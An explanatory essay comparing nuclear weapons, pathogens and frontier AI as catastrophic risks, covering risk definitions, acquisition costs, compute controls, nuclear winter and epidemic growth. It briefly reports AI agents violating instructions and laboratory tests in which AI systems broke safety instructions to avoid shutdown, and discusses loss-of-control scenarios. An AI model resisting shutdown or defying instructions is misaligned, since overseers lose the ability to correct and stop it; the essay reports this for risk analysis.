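# How biological, nuclear and AI threats differ as catastrophic risks

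## What is being compared

Nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often appear together on lists of threats that could kill millions of people or end civilisation. They have rather little in common beyond the scale of the harm people fear from them. A nuclear weapon is a device, a pathogen is an organism, and AI is a general technology that over a billion people use every week. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as a rough threshold for "catastrophic".

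### The three hazards

A nuclear weapon is a bomb or warhead that gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei or fusing light ones, and it releases far more energy for its weight than any chemical explosive. It kills through blast, heat, fire and radiation. Only two have struck cities, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that Congress ordered, uses those two as the basic examples of how such a weapon kills people and destroys buildings around the blast zone and starts fires that send smoke and pollutants into the air. According to *World nuclear forces*, the annual count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), nine states held about 12,187 nuclear weapons at the start of 2026. About 4,012 of these were with operational forces, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic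 missiles on high alert.

A pathogen is a microorganism, such as a virus or bacterium, that causes disease. A contagious pathogen spreads from person to person, so someone who starts an outbreak need only cause the first few infections. Outbreaks can also start unintentionally, when pathogens jump from animals to people or escape from laboratories. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, attributes the danger to pathogens' ability to infect, replicate, kill and spread, often before anyone notices. Natural pandemics are among the deadliest events in history, and the main concern it raises is that engineered strains could be much worse.

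An AI model is a computer program that learns its abilities from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international team of experts, describes how developers make one. They feed a network of simple connected units enormous amounts of text, images and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever the network gets something wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections. These strengths are numbers called the model weights, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers increasingly give these models a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a computer to type commands into. A system that plans and uses tools to pursue a goal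 with little supervision is called an AI agent.

An AI model could cause mass harm by helping people make weapons, by attacking the computer systems that hospitals, power grids and armies depend on, or by acting towards a goal that nobody wanted, without anyone managing to stop it. Unlike a nuclear weapon or a pathogen, it does not itself explode or infect people.

### Hazard, risk and risk profile

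A hazard is a thing or process that can cause harm, however likely that harm is. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's standard definition, *Hazard*, is close to this but leaves out armed conflict, which has its own body of law. Read literally, it covers a reactor accident but not a nuclear war, so anyone comparing catastrophic threats needs the broader definition.

Risk brings in the chance. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a paper whose definition engineers still use, explain the difference with the ocean. The ocean is a hazard to everyone who crosses it. In a rowboat the risk is great, and in a large liner it is small. They write this as

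risk = hazard / safeguards

which nobody is supposed to calculate with. The point is that more safeguards make a risk smaller and never bring it to zero.

Kaplan and Garrick's stricter, formal definition of risk is the full set of triplets (s, p, x), one for each scenario. Each triplet records what can happen, how likely it is, and what damage it would cause. Their formal definition of a hazard is the same set without the probabilities.

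Multiplying each probability in the set by its damage and adding the results gives the expected damage, a single number that Kaplan and Garrick thought was a misleading measure of risk. Suppose, for example, that hazard A kills 100 people every year, while hazard B kills nobody in most years but has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million. Expected deaths are 100 a year for both. Over a century, A kills 10,000 people, while B has about a 99% chance of killing nobody and about a 1% chance of killing a million or more. Safety engineers can study A's deaths every year and gradually reduce them, and hospitals can plan for them. With B, there is nothing to study until the year it overwhelms every hospital within reach. Quoting the probability alone is no better, since an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance might kill ten people or ten million.

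Engineers usually compare such hazards with an FN curve, which dates from work on nuclear safety in the 1960s. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, describes the method. For each number of deaths N, the curve shows the probability of an event that kills more than N people. Hazard A's curve starts high and drops to zero at 100 deaths, while Hazard B's is very low and stays flat up to a million.

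A curve needs probabilities, though, and these are hard to estimate for nuclear war and AI. Kaplan and Garrick separate frequency, which people get by counting repeated events, from probability, which measures a state of knowledge. Natural epidemics have a frequency, but there has never been a nuclear exchange between two nuclear-armed states or an AI catastrophe, so any figure for either is a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick also suggest putting the scenarios nobody has thought to list in a category called "other" and giving it a probability. Chin observes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover typically leave out the physical steps and hold instead that disaster is the default outcome once a superintelligent system exists, so this category may have to be large for AI.

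A risk profile describes a hazard by several separate properties instead of one number. It is cruder than an FN curve, but it records differences that even a perfect curve would omit. For example, a nuclear detonation and an epidemic that each have the same chance of killing a million people are identical on an FN curve. But the detonation does most of its damage at once, while the epidemic takes months, during which people can isolate the sick, restrict travel and work on a vaccine. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a hazard's properties determine which safeguards are possible.

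### A device, an organism and a general technology

A nuclear warhead is built for one purpose and kept in a particular place, and inspectors can in principle count it. A pathogen multiplies on its own and has no purpose, even if the person who releases it does. AI is harder to classify. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts from every region, notes that people increasingly class AI as a general-purpose technology, as broad in its uses as the steam engine, electricity and the internet. On that view, the question of how dangerous AI is would be about as broad as the same question about electricity. Unlike electricity, though, AI can write and run code and give tasks to other agents. The panel describes a shift from systems that produce text and other outputs towards systems that act, with less and less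 human oversight, and neither warheads nor pathogens have anything comparable.

All three hazards come from dual-use fields, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. Nuclear physics led to power stations as well as bombs, and the microbiology behind a biological weapon is largely the same as that behind a vaccine. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) draws on this in its analogy between AI and nuclear technology. The analogy is fair up to a point, but a reactor and a warhead are separate objects that share some materials and know-how, whereas the same AI model weights can be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes.

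Software security is the clearest case so far. In the spring of 2026, according to the United Nations panel, a model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system reputed to be unusually secure. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine. Advanced models also helped raise the number of security fixes in the Firefox browser from 20 or 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Defenders did this work, but an attacker with the same model could have looked for the same flaws and kept them secret. Because a model's capability can serve defence or attack, Chin counts the capability itself as the hazard, before anyone puts it to a particular use.

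### Which AI, which pathogen, which nuclear event

"AI risk" covers at least three roles that AI might play. First, AI can be a tool or weapon that does the damage after a person picks the target, as when criminals use a model to break into a hospital's network. Second, it can supply knowledge or designs for other weapons, in which case a pathogen or a bomb causes the deaths. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Third, AI can be an agent pursuing goals that nobody intended. The extreme form of this is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system's harmful actions. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, made a similar distinction in a United Nations (2026)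 press release, where he warned that there is currently no scientific guarantee against an AI catastrophe, whether caused by people with bad intentions or by the AI itself.

Evidence for the three roles is uneven. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, but it is less clear how bad these attacks could get. 80,000 Hours doubts that even the most damaging cyberattack would come close to causing human extinction, unless it enabled the use of another weapon. Chin cites work that treats cyberwar as a credible catastrophe in its own right. Both could be correct, since a catastrophe can be far less severe than extinction.

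On AI's role as an agent, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence from before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control. By July 2026, the UN panel was citing a growing number of cases in which AI agents violated their instructions, as well as laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These incidents are still far from a catastrophe, but people can now observe the behaviour on a small scale rather than argue about it purely in theory.

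The roles can also overlap. In Chin's example of a sudden loss of control, taken from fiction, a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons and builds drones. Some of the deaths have a biological cause, though no human planned them. Chin distinguishes this from a gradual loss of control, in which no single system is to blame and AI displaces human labour until people have little say over their own lives.

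The biological category is just as mixed. In 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail, killing five people and infecting 17 others, in what Chin calls one of the worst biological attacks in history. Anthrax bacteria multiply inside a victim, but the inhaled disease does not pass from person to person, so the toll depended on how many people came into contact with the spores. That pattern of harm is more like a chemical attack than a pandemic. The UN definition of biological hazards also includes toxins, which do not multiply at all. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes engineered pathogens from conventional weapons because those pathogens can copy themselves and spread around the world, but this is true only of contagious ones.

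A nuclear catastrophe can involve one explosion or thousands. The National Academies use four scenarios, ranging from a single detonation to larger exchanges. A single detonation would be a local disaster. A large war might also cause a worldwide one, nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* explains that soot that rises above the weather stays there for years, and reports that scientists disagree about the effect on the climate. The side that starts a war also can't control how large it becomes, because its opponent shoots back.

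Ratings of the three hazards depend heavily on which of these versions the rater has in mind. A single nuclear warhead is mostly controllable, because somebody chooses the time and the target, but a war between two large arsenals mostly isn't. The targeting software in a drone cannot spread by itself, but an AI agent able to copy its own weights to other computers might. Biology looks less dangerous than nuclear weapons if a rater compares the anthrax letters with a full nuclear war, but more dangerous if the comparison is between a pandemic and one terrorist bomb. The fairest comparison of worst cases uses a war between large arsenals, a contagious pathogen with pandemic potential, and a frontier model in a stated role.

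### The properties that separate them

Once the version of each threat is fixed, the comparison depends mostly on six properties. Acquisition covers the materials, knowledge and money someone needs to obtain the hazard. Self-replication is a hazard's ability to copy itself without a person making each copy, and it largely determines whether the harm can grow beyond where it started. Detectability is how likely outsiders are to notice a programme before it produces a weapon or system, or an event once it has begun. Attribution means establishing who or what caused an event, with enough confidence to act on it. Controllability is how far someone can decide when a harm starts, limit what it affects, and stop it. The last property, the capacity to bring about one of the other hazards, matters mainly for AI. Published rankings weight these properties differently. The properties also bear on the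 dispute over whether AI belongs with weapons of mass destruction, the official grouping of nuclear, biological, chemical and usually radiological weapons.

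## Materials, knowledge and cost

Acquiring a nuclear weapon, a dangerous pathogen or a frontier AI model takes some mix of material, know-how, money, people and time. The hardest requirement to meet is material for a bomb, hands-on skill for a pathogen, and compute (the hardware and operations used to train or run AI) for a frontier model. Compute is mainly a barrier for whoever trains the model first, since others may be able to copy it.

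### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction and in practice is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Uranium ore is fairly common, but only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that bombs use. The rest is chemically almost identical, so separating the two takes a large industrial plant. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so states have to make it in a reactor and extract it from highly radioactive fuel.

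The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, measures nuclear bomb material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount at which inspectors can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics have argued for decades that these figures are too high because an experienced weapons state can make a bomb with less, but the dispute is over a few kilograms. The chain reaction dies out if there is too little material, and better design can lower the minimum only so far.

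Design knowledge is a smaller obstacle than fissile material. Between 1964 and 1967, the US weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only published literature. They produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. They never had to build it, so the exercise did not test their engineering, and they had no fissile material to build it with.

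The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear bombs, cost the United States about $2 billion, close to $30 billion in today's money. Roughly nine-tenths of that went on building factories and producing fissile material. Nearly 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper that treats AI as a national security problem, puts the project's cost at 0.4% of US GDP. The same share of today's economy would be more than $120 billion. Later programmes cost far less, and North Korea completed one while very poor, but it needed decades and the full resources of a state.

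Ten states have built nuclear weapons, including the nine that have them now and South Africa, which dismantled its six. Iraq and Libya tried for years and failed. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has come close. A group that could never build an enrichment plant might still try to steal highly enriched uranium, since states hold more than a thousand tonnes of it, enough for tens of thousands of bombs. The barrier for terrorists is therefore mostly the security around existing stocks.

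### Pathogens

Biology has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Many dangerous organisms occur in nature, laboratories keep them for ordinary research, and much of the equipment for growing them also makes vaccines and medicines. *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, accepts this but concludes that mass-casualty weapons are neither cheap nor easy to make, mainly because skill in handling pathogens is a greater barrier than obtaining them. Nuclear materials have predictable physical properties, whereas living organisms evolve and are sensitive to how they are handled. Because organisms can behave unexpectedly at every stage of development and use, working with them takes long trial and error that published methods can't replace.

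The article also argues that if biological weapons were easy to develop, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded. This argument is weaker, because few groups have tried and some states stopped for reasons other than difficulty. The United States chose to end a working programme in 1969. The Soviet Union continued its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people.

The most informative failure is that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult. By the early 1990s it had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and most estimates put its assets in the hundreds of millions of dollars. It tried and failed to make a weapon from botulinum toxin, then tried anthrax. In the summer of 1993, members sprayed what they believed was anthrax from the roof of the cult's building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody caught the disease. Genetic analysis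 years later showed that the cult had grown a strain that vets use as a vaccine. Aum did manage to make sarin, a chemical nerve agent, and released it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people. It had also bought a sheep station in Western Australia and looked for uranium there, but this did not lead to a weapon.

People draw different lessons from Aum's failure. If a rich group with scientists and several years to work couldn't do it, perhaps very few could. But Aum was a strange organisation whose leader valued loyalty over competence, and a better-run group might have made fewer mistakes. Whichever reading is right, the anthrax letters of 2001 support the emphasis on skill. The FBI concluded that they were the work of a US Army microbiologist with decades of experience of anthrax, which would mean that one trained person succeeded where Aum had failed despite its wealth.

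Neither case involved a disease that spreads between people, so both are weaker evidence about contagious pathogens, for which quantity matters less. The skill barrier is also less permanent than the nuclear barrier, which is access to material such as plutonium and can't be overcome by training more people. Universities train more biologists every year, and AI models may be able to supply some of the advice that Aum lacked.

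### Training a model and copying one

Developers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published this number, or at least an upper limit on it, for the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

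Training a model with 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million to $210 million, assuming chips rent for $2 to $3 an hour. An H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, can do about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, the training would take about 70 million chip-hours, or almost four months on 25,000 chips. Many runs cost less. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Mollick's note on his blog.

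The largest runs probably cost much more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, guesses that Anthropic's next big model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations to train. At the same prices, that would cost $2 billion to $3 billion, though newer chips should lower the cost. Developers also pay for failed runs, experiments and the very high salaries of some researchers.

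Few organisations can afford this. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models, but a larger group has been close behind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests of AI ability into a single scale and placed 179 models on it. In late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other and the top score was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the tenth-best model was four or five months behind the best.

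Copying a finished model costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* contrasts this with nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and the research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese and are still some months behind. So a group that could never train a frontier model can wait a few months and download one nearly as good, and nobody can then recall it. A thief who breaks into a developer's network can take the weights without waiting for a release.

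The copy is also a starting point for further training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, says OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. Yet their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, barely changed. Most of the improvement must therefore have come later, mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and an algorithm rewards success. That takes compute and expertise too, but whoever has the weights can skip the first stage.

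Running a model still requires hardware, though small models need very little. In November 2026 Willison was using a Qwen model with 27 billion weights on a laptop. The largest models need a server with several specialised chips, which costs tens of dollars an hour to rent. Almost any criminal group could afford that, but the server would run only a few copies at a time, whereas a large company can run many thousands of agents at once. Unlike a published laboratory method, which needs someone skilled to carry it out, a file of weights needs only a suitable computer.

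### Are AI chips like enriched uranium?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments should treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium, to keep them away from terrorists and small pariah states. Governments limited the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by restricting what goes into them, and in their view such export controls helped keep catastrophes rare. Chips look suitable for similar controls. Making them is as intricate as enriching uranium, only a few companies can do it, and Taiwan is central to the supply. Because chips are physical objects, officials can also count and track them much more easily than algorithms and data.

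This matters only if compute determines what a model can do. Hendrycks and colleagues say it largely does, just as the quantity of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. They cite a 96.5% correlation between the compute used to train a model and its test scores. They also cite scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly with more compute and have held across fifteen orders of magnitude.

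The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers were improving their algorithms over the same years in which they were buying more chips, and Ho and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell which of the two produced the gains. They try to separate them by comparing models from the same family, which share a training recipe but differ in size. They write a model's capability C as

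C = k log F + b

where F is the training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models give an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If C stays fixed while b rises, the compute needed falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

After one year, then, a developer needs one-sixth of the compute to match an existing model, and after two years, one thirty-sixth. Over those two years, the cost of a $150 million training run falls to about $4 million, even if chips get no cheaper.

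Weapons designers have made great progress since 1945, but a bomb still needs kilograms of plutonium or other fissile material, and the IAEA has kept its main thresholds for such material, called significant quantities, since the 1970s. Lawmakers have tried to set a similar threshold for AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, according to 凤凰网. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and little more than a year later some of the models advancing the frontier already fall below that threshold. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 since June.

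The sixfold figure is very uncertain. It depends heavily on k, which comes from just twelve models, all made by Meta, and the plausible range runs from no gain to a factor of 50 a year. An earlier study of models from 2012 to 2023 found a factor of about 3. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model has fallen by a factor of 16 to 60 a year since 2023. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient algorithms with huge amounts of compute, which would make these models unusually easy to match with less compute.

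The table works out what each rate would mean if chip prices stayed the same.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Compute needed after two years | Time for a $150 million run to cost $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1/9 | 4.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | 1/36 | 2.8 years |
| MIRI, low | 16-fold | 1/256 | 1.8 years |
| MIRI, high | 60-fold | 1/3,600 | 1.2 years |

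Even at the slowest of these rates, a small company could afford today's $150 million model in about five years. Kaplan goes further than the table, saying that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to 凤凰网, he thinks a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run.

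Yet Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, a laboratory with as many good researchers as Anthropic but a hundredth of the research compute would make progress at about an eighth of the speed. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, likewise assume that spending on compute contributes to algorithmic progress, so a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of compute. A group with few chips would have to rely on other people's discoveries. Researchers publish many of these, so the shortage would hold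 back a follower less than a group trying to lead.

Some discoveries may be of little use to a small operator. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. Some real evidence also suggests that progress is slow at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. With runs of 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than double each year, which is far below sixfold. The experiment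 probably misses some progress, because it covered only the first stage of training and fairly easy tests.

The amount of compute that dangerous capabilities need also matters. backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking who has compute. Nesov replied with a hypothetical case in which Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, took 3 × 10^26 operations, and improvements since then have cut the requirement threefold. Matching it would still take 10^26 operations, or tens of thousands of chips running for months. A cult as rich as Aum might find the money but would have more trouble finding the chips and engineers.

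Scarce chips are therefore much more like uranium for a group trying to lead the field than for one trying to catch up. No group can get far ahead without them. But if training becomes six times more efficient each year, a group with a hundredth of the leaders' compute could train a model as good as today's best in about two and a half years, whereas a group without fissile material cannot build a nuclear bomb however long it waits. Chip controls can impose that delay only if the leading models' weights stay secret. If a comparable open-weight model appears within months, the group can download it, and the controls then limit only how many copies it can run.

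## Self-replication and the growth of harm

A contagious pathogen, or an AI model able to copy itself, may cause growing harm without further action by the person who released it, whereas one nuclear warhead can destroy only one target. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, based a famous warning on this difference in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for the magazine Wired. He contrasted nuclear, biological and chemical weapons with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He wrote that nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and secret information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large facilities. The newer technologies would need only knowledge, and their products could multiply. A bomb "is blown up only once", he wrote, but one robot can become many. He feared that individuals, or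 a single laboratory accident, could then cause destruction that once only a government could cause.

A hazard can be easy to acquire or self-replicating without being both, though Joy treats the two properties as going together. Smallpox virus is very hard to get because it officially exists in only two laboratories, but it would spread by itself if it escaped.

### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear explosion begins with exponential growth. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, and each of these can split another nucleus. If two of them do so each time, the number of splitting nuclei doubles about every ten billionths of a second. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10^24 nuclei, so about 80 doublings can split them all in less than a millionth of a second.

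The chain reaction soon stops itself. Its energy heats the metal, which expands until too many neutrons escape for the reaction to continue. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, and less than one kilogram of it split before the bomb blew apart.

The physicists of the Manhattan Project worried that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, which would have been runaway growth of the kind Joy fears, but the reaction stayed inside the device. Joy writes that a revised calculation cut the chance of ignition to three in a million. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, that number was the highest risk the physicist Arthur Compton would accept, and the calculated risk was lower.

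Blast damage therefore depends on how many weapons explode and on the yield of each, meaning the energy it releases. The blast wave weakens as its energy spreads through more air, and the volume of air grows with the cube of the distance. So the distance at which a blast can still flatten a house grows with the cube root of the yield Y, and the damaged area grows with the square of that distance:

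radius ∝ Y^(1/3)

area ∝ Y^(2/3)

A bomb with 100 times the yield of another damages about 21.5 times the area. A hundred of the smaller bombs would damage 100 times the area if the areas they hit did not overlap. This is one reason the nuclear powers moved from a few enormous bombs to many smaller warheads, though more accurate missiles also helped.

In clear air, the area that heat from a nuclear fireball can ignite grows roughly in proportion to the yield, faster than the area of blast damage, because the heat spreads over the surface of a sphere. Haze and hills reduce the area ignited. Once fires start, their energy comes from the city's own buildings and fuel, and separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides. Such fires can emit many times more material than the mushroom cloud contains, according to the National Academies report. Fire spreading from house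 to house is the closest thing to self-replication in a nuclear attack, but it stops when it runs out of fuel.

### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter could kill people in countries that no weapon hit. Soot is dark, so sunlight warms it and the air around it, and the warm air carries the soot higher. If the soot reaches the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it spreads around the world. The ground then cools, growing seasons shorten and harvests fail.

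The largest estimates of deaths from nuclear war depend on this chain of events. The review *Extinction of the human species* cites modelling in which more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The table gives some of the scenarios behind those figures. A kiloton is the energy released by exploding 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

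| Warheads on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Direct deaths rise more slowly than the number of warheads, presumably because the first warheads hit the most crowded places. Hunger threatens between nine and eighteen times as many people as the explosions kill. In CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a summary of a Stanford University lecture, Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who worked on these estimates, puts deaths from explosions in the hundreds of millions, with up to ten times as many from environmental change and the breakdown of society.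 His figures come from the same research group, so they add no independent support.

The hunger figures assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals. If the world shared its food equally, wasted none at home and gave all the animal feed to people, there would be enough for everyone even after the 500-warhead war. Most of those 2.5 billion deaths would therefore depend on what governments and traders did. In the largest war, production of the main crops would fall by about 90%, too much for any way of sharing food to make up for.

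The largest war in the table may also be unrealistically large. It uses 4,400 warheads, more than SIPRI counted with operational forces at the start of 2026. The largest of the National Academies' four scenarios uses 2,000. The National Academies found that some earlier studies assumed states would fire their entire arsenals, and consider it more likely that they would fire about half. A realistic attack would also hit missile silos and bases, where there is much less to burn than in a city.

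Researchers largely agree that a great deal of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet, according to the Arms Control Association, but they disagree about how much would get there. University scientists and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while scientists at the US weapons laboratories, Livermore and Los Alamos, mostly don't. The association's article attributes much of this split to the laboratories' interest in a strong nuclear posture. That interest could well bias them, and a wish for disarmament could bias their opponents, but neither motive is evidence about how high the smoke would rise.

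A Los Alamos team predicted much less soot in the stratosphere than the highest estimates, but its simulation used dry air. Tarshish and Romps (2022), in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, found that their simulated plumes needed the heat released by condensing water vapour to reach heights where soot could alter the climate. They conclude that nobody should use dry simulations to study how high firestorms lift smoke. But condensing water also makes rain, which removes soot, and the National Academies list this removal among the major unknowns. The Los Alamos result may therefore be too low, but that does not mean the highest estimates are right.

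Evidence from real fires is mixed. In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, and Carl Sagan, one of the scientists behind the nuclear winter theory, predicted a regional version of it. Андреев (2026), in *"Опасения подтверждаются". Два слова в старом бортжурнале напугали ученых*, a report for the Russian state news agency, writes that the smoke blocked 75 to 80% of the sunlight beneath it but stayed below about 6,100 metres and soon washed out of the air. Sagan was wrong about Kuwait, but hundreds of separate well fires are a poor model of a burning city.

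Smoke from Canadian wildfires reached the stratosphere in 2017, and sunlight lifted it further, as the theory predicts. Popular Science's *Recent wildfire smoke was so devastating* reports that it lasted about 40% less time than researchers had first calculated. There was far too little smoke to test any effect on climate.

Hiroshima is the only city burned after a nuclear attack that has left a useful new clue about how high the smoke rose. At 10:52, 97 minutes after the explosion, the navigator of the plane that dropped the bomb wrote "Cloud gone" in his log. A taller column of smoke stays above the horizon for longer as a plane flies away, so researchers could use the entry to estimate the column's height. Hindustan Times' *‘Cloud gone’* (2026) gives the result as more than 11 kilometres, much higher than the Kuwaiti smoke. That may still be short of the stratosphere, which in August usually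 begins at around 15 kilometres or more over southern Japan, but sunlight could have warmed the soot and lifted it the rest of the way.

A worldwide famine after a large nuclear war is a serious possibility, but nobody can yet give it a reliable probability. A United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war is due to report in 2027. It was still working when Pugwash, a scientists' disarmament group, published its collection of papers, *The Effects of a Nuclear War*, in November 2026.

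Soot also heats the stratosphere and changes its chemistry, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates thousands of extra skin-cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia even after a war confined to India and Pakistan. This number is tiny compared with the famine estimates. In simulations by Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), reported in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, a small war in the tropics depletes more ozone than a large one outside them.

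*Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, warns that even if a limited nuclear exchange did not cool the climate, it could push up food prices and bring down water and power systems far from the explosions.

Joy was right that a bomb goes off only once, but his contrast with self-replicating threats is a poor guide to scale, because a nuclear war might harm almost everyone on Earth without anything copying itself. Replication reduces how large the first event must be to cause a worldwide catastrophe. A nuclear catastrophe on that scale needs hundreds or thousands of explosions, each from a weapon that someone built beforehand.

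### Contagious pathogens

An epidemic can start from one infection. Its growth depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. If R stays constant, each generation of infections is R times as large as the one before, so one case leads to

new cases in generation n = R^n

If each case infects two others on average (R = 2), the tenth generation has 1,024 times as many cases as the start. If each generation takes five days, roughly the figure for early COVID-19, this growth takes 50 days. When R is below 1, the chain of infections dies out.

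The growth can't continue for long, because a virus runs out of people to infect. At R = 2, once half the population is immune, each infected person meets only enough susceptible people to infect one other, and new infections start to fall. They don't stop at once, because many people are still infectious and go on infecting others.

A standard formula gives the total. Let z be the share of the population that eventually catches the disease. Each of those people exposes R others, chosen at random, so the average person gets Rz exposures over the whole epidemic. When exposures fall at random, the chance of escaping them all is exp(−Rz), and the people who escape are the share 1 − z. Therefore

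z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

At R = 2 the solution is about 0.80, so four-fifths of the population catches it.

| R | New cases in the tenth generation, from one case | Share eventually infected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58 | 58% |
| 2 | 1,024 | 80% |
| 3 | 59,049 | 94% |

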